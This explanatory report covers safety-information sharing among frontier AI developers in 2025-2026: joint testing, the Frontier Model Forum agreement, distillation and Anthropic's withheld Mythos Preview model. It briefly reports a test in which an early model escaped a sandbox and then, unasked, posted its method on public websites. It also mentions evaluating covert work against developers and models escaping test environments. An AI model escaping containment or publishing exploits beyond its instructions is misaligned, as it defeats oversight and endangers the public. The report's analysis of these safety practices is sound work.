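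Anthropic let OpenAI test Claude for safety while trying to keep Claude out of OpenAI's products. In June, the month the joint tests began, Anthropic withdrew most Claude access from the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing power.

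Less than four weeks after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, the two companies still published their reports on the joint exercise, and each thanked the other's researchers. But the testing had finished before the cut-off, so neither company had to decide whether to continue it. If Anthropic had discovered the alleged breach in June, it might have ended the tests as well. The Decoder saw competition over programming as a likely motive for the cut-off, and that competition would have been just as strong in June.

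### Whether rivals could test unreleased models

Customers had been using all six models for some time before the tests, so the results came too late to affect the release of those models, though they could influence the next one. Bowman and colleagues took some reassurance from the earlier use, since it made further major surprises unlikely.

Letting a rival test an unreleased model would require much more trust. The rival would learn what the model could do and roughly when customers might get it, which also raises antitrust questions. It could also benefit commercially from an alarming report, which might delay the launch. The developer could reasonably suspect the rival of exaggerating, and would have to decide quickly whether it had found a real danger or had misused the model's tools. In 2025 the companies had weeks to sort out such misunderstandings and no launch date to meet.

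The companies also drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI hoped it would show how to evaluate safety across the industry, and thought shared testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing, because it took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials could reach more developers. Companies can also study competitors' public models without a joint exercise. In later research from a programme for visiting fellows, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, using more than 300,000 scenarios in which one principle conflicted with another.

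In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a more formal arrangement. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* relayed a report by The Information that a legally binding agreement would give each company API access to the other's models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep data from the tests, which would address part of the problem behind the 2025 dispute, although engineers could still remember what they learned. The proposal covered only commercially available models. Rai (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the agreement was not complete and its details could change. There appears to be no public report that the companies signed it, repeated the 2025 exercise or let each other test an unreleased model.

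OpenAI has instead opened unreleased models to organisations that do not compete with it. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo can examine selected unreleased models and their training data to judge whether the models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can also see source code and talk to the engineers responsible. For its 2025 tests, Anthropic had only API access and could not read o3's reasoning.

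The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes fears at both companies that even these evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone placed inside one lab from working at another at the same time. According to unnamed people familiar with the talks, as late as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones.

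## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share threats and dangerous capabilities

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in the most advanced AI models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, along with four other companies, were already part of this standing agreement when they carried out their one-off 2025 tests.

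OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that it is an industry-supported non-profit (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum has a policy against lobbying and writes guidance on managing the risks of advanced AI. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it has worked with a research fund to allocate more than $10 million, some of it for a test of what models can do in virology. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

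### What the agreement covers

Members can share three kinds of information:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampered training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, computer attacks, autonomous action |

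The agreement covers only dangers specific to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Companies have other channels for problems common to AI in general.

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and restricted to members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum had spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed. During that time, it also tried some simpler exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing this information anyway, so they gave up little by telling their rivals. The agreement also allows members to share information they would never publish.

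Recipients may use the information only for the safety and security purposes that the agreement lists. For example, they can add a new jailbreak to their tests or create training examples that teach their own model to resist it. They can also use the information to improve their monitoring, plan for incidents, do safety research or write internal policies.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members had already shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a student or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside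 the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many warnings were shared and describes none of them, so outsiders can't verify this claim. Its examples of shared information are also the easiest things for rivals to exchange. A company can immediately try a competitor's list of jailbreaks on its own model, and the list reveals very little about the competitor's next product. Sharing a warning about an unreleased model would be a much harder test of the agreement, but the Forum has not described such a warning.

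### Sharing, reporting and response

In a brief published in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum complains that people often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. It separates them as follows:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
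| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in every direction | Usually a company informing an authority | The developer's own teams and those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering from it |

Suppose a developer finds that an oddly worded question makes its chatbot reveal part of a recipe for a toxin, and fixes the fault before anyone is hurt. The Forum would treat this as a near miss, which the developer could choose to share so that others could try the same question on their own models. If someone used the recipe, the developer might have a legal duty to report the incident to an authority. The response would include finding the account responsible and cutting it off.

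The Forum wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly. It argues that serious cases would be hard to find if companies had to report every anomaly, and that companies would interpret a vague rule differently. It also warns that a company may send a poor report if the deadline comes before it has worked out what happened. A government office that receives reports still needs people who can act on them.

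Sharing with rivals depends more on trust than reporting does, because the law can compel a company to report but nothing compels it to share. A company that warns its rivals gets something back only if they later do the same. As the Forum points out, fear of regulators, rivals or lawsuits can also stop a company from sharing. If a company tells five competitors in March that its model can help attackers, and an attack follows in May, the warning will give the victims' lawyers good evidence of what the company knew and when.

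The agreement limits how recipients may use a warning, which eases companies' fear of rivals, but only governments and courts can ease their fear of regulators and lawsuits. Meserole asked for clear guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to government agencies.

This arrangement is convenient for the Forum's members, which are the companies that would have to do the reporting. If near misses stay in a private channel, six companies decide among themselves which ones matter, and the public may never hear about the rest. The Forum is probably right that companies would share less if each warning were treated as an admission of fault. But a near miss at one company can be the best evidence that all of them need a stricter rule, and the Forum's design includes no reliable way to get that evidence to regulators.

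### A dangerous capability found before release

Suppose a member discovers, a month before a launch, that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help. The agreement covers this because it is a capability of concern, but sharing is voluntary, so the company may say nothing.

If the company does share, it can tell the other five members what the model did, which test revealed it, and which safeguards worked or failed. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep such exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, so the company does not have to explain how it trained the model. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it would hand over the weights. None of the three categories covers release dates or plans to delay, so the other members could learn that the model is dangerous without learning whether it will soon be released.

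Another member that receives the warning can run the same test on its own unreleased model. It is not allowed to use the information to make that model better at breaking into networks, though this rule is as hard to enforce as Anthropic's distinction between safety testing and competitive study was in 2025.

As the Forum describes it, the agreement does not oblige the second member to run the test, reply or delay its launch. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, found it unclear from public information how binding the agreement was or whether anyone enforced it. Lawyers worked on it for a year, so the limits on use are presumably contractually binding, but the Forum has not said what happens to a member that breaks them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*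 (2026).

A warning can still change what a rival company does if that company had underrated the danger, because it can repeat the test on its own model instead of taking the sender's word. A warning won't sway a company that already knows the risk and expects to profit anyway.

Rivals may also know most of this information already. Meserole argued that the hacking skills of the 2026 models followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. In 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database. By the summer of 2025, researchers at Berkeley had used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's own agent had found about 20. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed every task in a standard set of security challenges. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a version of OpenAI's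 GPT-5.5 had solved one of its complex simulated networks. The tests were different, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have needed Anthropic to tell it that such a model was possible.

If Meserole is right, a warning between leading developers is most useful for its details, such as a test the rival has not thought of or a safeguard that failed, but companies are most reluctant to share those details. Members can also miss them if they share too much with each other. The Forum warns against passing on information without context or priority, and a security team that receives dozens of alerts a week could easily overlook the one about hospitals.

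### When a model under test reaches outside systems

A model can do harm before its release if it gets into computer systems outside the test. The developer and the affected organisation then have to stop it and repair the damage. If the incident is legally reportable, the developer must also notify an authority within a set period. Other developers hear about it only if the company chooses to tell them, and the Forum has published no deadline for doing so. A company could wait weeks after discovering an incident to warn its rivals and still keep to the agreement as the Forum describes it.

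Such a delay would matter most if several developers used the same contractor to run their tests. A mistake in the contractor's set-up could let each client's model escape the test environment in the same way, and the first client to notice could prevent the next incident by warning the others. The agreement might not cover that warning. The Forum lists autonomous action by models as a capability of concern, but the fault might lie in an ordinary network setting rather than in a model. The contractor would not be a party to the agreement, but it could warn its other clients itself if its contracts let it discuss one client's tests with another.

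The White House has concentrated on each company's own controls. On 3 December 2026, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an AI accord with the administration. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Each was also to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by then to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to set minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The commitments CNA listed do not include a duty to warn other developers.

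### Sharing information about distillation

The companies have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders who copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and many let customers do it for products that do not compete with theirs. They object when a competitor does it without permission. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carried a Bloomberg report that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about such copying. They wanted to detect it, identify those responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

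The companies give a safety reason for this. According to Meserole, distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its developer's safeguards. If the copier then publishes the new model's weights, the original developer gains little from having restricted its own model.

Unauthorised distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, a person familiar with US officials' findings told Bloomberg. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, which makes the models cheaper to use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to extract Claude's abilities, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The American companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying, though they said the volume of large-scale requests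 indicated how much copying was being attempted.

None of the three loses much by sharing this information. A company can describe a suspicious pattern of requests without revealing what its next model can do, and the rival it helps is defending itself against the same competitors. Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking Claude's terms of service less than a year earlier, but both had reason to cooperate here. The exchange is good evidence that the Forum's channel works, but little evidence of whether a company would send a warning that hurt its own sales.

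The exchange also tests the limits on how members may use information. Extracting a model's abilities against its terms of service plausibly counts as unauthorised access, one of the threats the agreement covers. But blocking a competitor from copying a model protects revenue as well as safety. Bloomberg's sources said the companies were limiting what they shared because they did not know what antitrust rules allowed. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

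Meserole asked for guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had proposed a new centre for sharing information, partly to deal with copying. Meserole thought strengthening existing channels, which include the Forum's own, would be faster and more effective.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

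A company can warn its rivals about a danger without sharing how to fix it. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff to find out how often developers withhold safety work. It concludes with confidence that they keep some of it internal, but its conclusions about why are much more tentative.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Much of that work concerned practical problems such as hate speech and bioweapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish work on a policy problem without offering a solution.

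Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months and convince several colleagues before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report that the essay cites. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, under which staff weigh the value of publishing against the effort it takes and the risk that others will misuse the work.

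These are a few recollections, mostly anonymous, and many of the reasons for not publishing are harmless. A good paper takes months to write, which may not seem worthwhile for a small improvement to a safety filter. Publishing a successful jailbreak would help attackers. Some people also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI could learn to misbehave.

The essay also lists commercial motives. A company may want customers to think that it alone is safe, or hope to comply with a future law before its competitors can. If it has found a protection that costs too much to use, publishing it would lead people to ask why its own products lack it. The essay cites a 2025 study of self-driving car companies by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which staff described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and one called data "the new gold". Car makers differ from AI laboratories, but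 they also have to decide whether to give a rival information that could prevent accidents.

The Forum's private channel helps with the first group of reasons. Members can exchange a dangerous jailbreak without showing it to attackers, and they can send rough results without writing a paper. The channel does nothing about commercial motives, because a company that wants to be the only safe supplier has no more reason to tell five competitors privately than to tell everyone. The essay's criticism was that the agreement seemed to cover dangerous capabilities but not the methods for controlling them. The Forum later reported that members had exchanged improved safety procedures, which partly answers this criticism, though each member still chooses which methods to share.

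One possible benefit of secrecy is that a company that cannot use its rivals' safety work has to employ its own specialists, who may understand their protections better than a team that copied them. But several teams may spend months on the same problem while someone releases a model that a competitor already knew how to make safer. Staff also talk to each other, and a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", though that favours companies whose employees already know one another.

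### Who knew about the cryptography findings

Anthropic's recent encryption research partly shows who hears about a discovery before the public does. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to help find attacks on encryption methods, and published the attacks in July 2026. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and timed its announcement to coincide with a notice to other cryptographers. It had also given advance copies to the US government and to unnamed "industry partners".

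Anthropic handled the theoretical attack it disclosed on 30 November in a similar way. It had shown drafts to a group of outside cryptographers, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). ABC News' *Do not ignore this* (2026) reported that Anthropic also shared the research with the US government.

Two days later eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed US government advice to adopt newer encryption standards quickly. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and mentions no discovery. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company that also signed, wrote online, "Yes, we were briefed on something." According to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*,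 he added that he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older kinds of encryption, was affected.

Anthropic's November attack concerned the newer standards, so Prince had probably heard about a different finding. US agencies said the same day that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and officials and the companies repeated that assessment at the White House on 3 December.

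Prince did not say who had briefed him, and Cloudflare is not one of Anthropic's main competitors in building AI models. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google heard of Anthropic's findings before publication, or whether Anthropic heard of theirs. The joint statement shows that the companies were in contact by 2 December. Its signatories differed from the Forum's membership, since Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle signed without being members and Meta, a member, did not sign.

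## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: a withheld model shared with selected companies

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it let selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public, but the selected companies included a few that build competing AI models.

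Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it was so good at breaking into computers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance, and often worked out how to exploit them. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared such a model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year.

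Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Internal use also carried risks. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

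### Partners and terms of access

Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

Partners used the model through an API or a cloud service. Their terms limited them to cybersecurity work, such as searching their own code for flaws or testing their own systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic covered the first $100 million of use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

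Anthropic used detectors to monitor partners' use of the model for clearly malicious work, such as building a computer worm, and for work that could serve either attack or defence. The detectors did not block anything, because defenders often need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic relied on vetting partners beforehand and planned to block more requests in any version for the general public.

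Partners were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", but the announcement did not require them to report their findings to Anthropic. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

At least four of the eleven named partners train large AI models. Google is the most direct competitor, and Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA also have their own models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the named partners. Four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, including Anthropic, were therefore in the project from the start, but OpenAI and Meta apparently were not.

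### Whether Anthropic consulted its rivals

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic consulted any rival before deciding to withhold the model. The announcement mentions continuing discussions with US government officials, and the system card's account of the release decision covers the internal review, the test results and outside testing. Neither document describes a conversation with another developer about whether to release the model.

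Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Google, Microsoft or Amazon may already have known what it could do. That does not mean Anthropic let them influence its decision to withhold the model. Other companies could have learned of the model from a leak in Anthropic's publishing system. At the launch, Anthropic invited the rest of the AI industry to help set standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually run the work.

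Anthropic could hold back its own model without a rival's agreement. Consulting rivals would have mattered more for what came next, because the time Anthropic gained depended on when OpenAI or Google would have an equivalent model and what they planned to do with it.

### How strong the evidence of danger was

To attack software, a model must find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to the model. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's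 normal defences.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview's ability to attack a simulated company network. The attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

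AISI later received a newer version of the model and published further results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* They included a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, reported in May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
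| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Each model made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between three and six successes could be chance. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the models really differ.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The models started with network access, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

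The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that, after the launch, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, they may have found more only because they were spending much more on the search. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, but only one proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that the model was better than others at finding flaws.

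Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the danger was more than hype. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also thought the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves time for both attackers and defenders.

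### How soon OpenAI caught up

Anthropic's lead looked very short in AISI's test. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had, and AISI reported this before the end of April, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. People could have expected a close competitor, since a week after the launch Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* had already placed OpenAI's next model in the same class of larger models.

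GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were less closely matched than they appeared, because the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI put the partners' version seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead, so by that measure OpenAI was still a few months behind.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. By withholding its own model, Anthropic mainly gained a short period of time, and its value depended on how much software people could repair before it ended.

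Sharing the model with selected companies makes the case for restraint different from the one in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 under a staged release, partly to study the risks, and outsiders complained that they could not work on defences. Anthropic gave the people who maintain important software a head start. That head start could be useful even if OpenAI did not wait, although every additional month would have helped.

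A rival's quick match also raises doubts about the original warning. Sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that releasing Mythos Preview would have been safe. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits, and a model sold to the public normally has safeguards that AISI's tests do not measure.

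### Whether the head start was long enough

Anthropic defends selective access by arguing that defenders will benefit most from such models in the long run, but that attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release them carelessly. It wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Companies repairing their own code had impressive early results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

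Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, was much slower to repair. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Someone must reproduce each flaw, check how serious it is, write a report and design a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

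*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review of Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months, shows that only 202 of the 26,153 reported findings were listed as fixed. Most had not yet reached the software's maintainers. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and the ledger may be incomplete, since Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes. Even 421 fixes would be under 2% of the findings, although many of the findings were minor or unconfirmed.

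Anthropic also overestimated how serious many flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Sending volunteers too many exaggerated warnings can delay their work on the flaws that matter.

The slow repairs support Anthropic's claim that defenders needed time, but they also show that finding flaws faster is not enough. If a rival can build a similar model within months, defenders may need money and staff for repairs more than another list of flaws. A leaked list is dangerous until someone fixes the flaws. Unauthorised people can also gain access to the model, and SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) described reports that someone had done so through an outside vendor. By 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained exactly what had gone wrong.

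### Who benefits from selective access

In April 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that Project Glasswing could break US antitrust law, specifically the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. Her two main concerns were that the partners were sharing technical information in private and that only they could use the model to secure their products. Google could make its browser safer before smaller competitors could do the same, and CrowdStrike could get ahead of smaller security companies. If Anthropic then released the model to everyone, the excluded companies would be easier to attack.

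Her browser example is not entirely convincing, because Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had access. The argument is stronger for security companies, which can use the model to improve the services they sell. It also applies to AI developers. Google's engineers, unlike OpenAI's, could learn what Anthropic's best model did well by using it for a few weeks, even if they followed the rules on cybersecurity. Singh noted that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who maintained critical infrastructure.

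In June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable public-interest test, but Anthropic still chose the partners.

Anthropic could also profit from warning about its own product. It was telling customers that it had the best model, and Project Glasswing introduced dozens of large companies to a service they would later pay for. Singh compared the warning with OpenAI's about GPT-2, a model that had not led to large-scale harm. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust claims it would not support with details. Anthropic did have a good reason to withhold some details until the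 flaws were fixed. A few of its investors were also partners in the project. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

None of this shows that the warning was insincere. Anthropic gave up several months of general sales, and outside tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at writing exploits. But a company can exaggerate a real danger, so outsiders would need to know why Anthropic chose each partner and how long the restriction would last. Singh recommended that Anthropic ask the US Department of Justice to review the arrangement. Officials could check that partners shared only security information and did not use the model to improve their commercial products.

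### From a withheld model to a public version with safeguards

Anthropic always intended to sell models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, for general customers. The company may have been closer to adequate safeguards than its statement suggested, but the short gap makes it hard to tell how high a standard it had set.

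Later versions kept this pairing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. From October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions, and existing Glasswing members moved to one of these levels. Mythos 5.2 costs about two-thirds less per token than Mythos Preview did.

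Anthropic therefore now withholds only the version without full safeguards. Ordinary customers can use the safeguarded model for other work, but anyone who finds a reliable jailbreak for Fable could get some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Customers would get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access to the less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak.

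The two companies reached much the same arrangement within five months of each other, and they could have done so without any agreement between them. A publication norm may be forming, as OpenAI had hoped in 2019. The arrangement may also be the obvious commercial solution, since a company can sell the model to almost everyone and still restrict its most dangerous uses.

### Showing the model to a government first

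A developer can also show a dangerous model to a government before any company gets it. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to government organisations to test before launch. In August 2026 the White House set up a more regular process at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Developers could voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

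The process reportedly covers closed models that are among the most advanced and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials asked for models that were almost ready to launch. During the review, each model would stay in a secure environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff would have limited use of it. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

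Officials do not sell a competing model, so a developer can show them its model without giving a rival a commercial advantage. They can also compare models from several companies and may discover that two developers have found the same danger. But the government may then give early access to "trusted partners", whose names it has not published. If these partners include other AI developers, the process raises the same concerns about favouritism as Project Glasswing, with officials deciding which companies benefit.

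Thirty days is also too short for most repairs. A government review might identify a dangerous model in that time, but security researchers usually allow 90 days for a fix before publishing a software flaw, and Project Glasswing's open-source backlog lasted longer than that.

The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know less about it than about Project Glasswing. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from large companies. The process appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, even though developers cannot withdraw them after release. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on the subject, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI, but under the June order the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers. That agency also gathers intelligence by breaking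 into foreign computers, so it may have reasons to leave some flaws unfixed.

The US government has gone beyond voluntary review at least once. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend all access to both models under export-control rules. The government later approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

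## The 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their best hacking models in 2026 without any known agreement to do so. By late summer they were in private talks with Google DeepMind about safety across the industry. OpenAI has said the three were working on common standards and a body to set them. None of the companies has said publicly that the talks covered a joint slowdown or the release date of any model.

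### How the talks began

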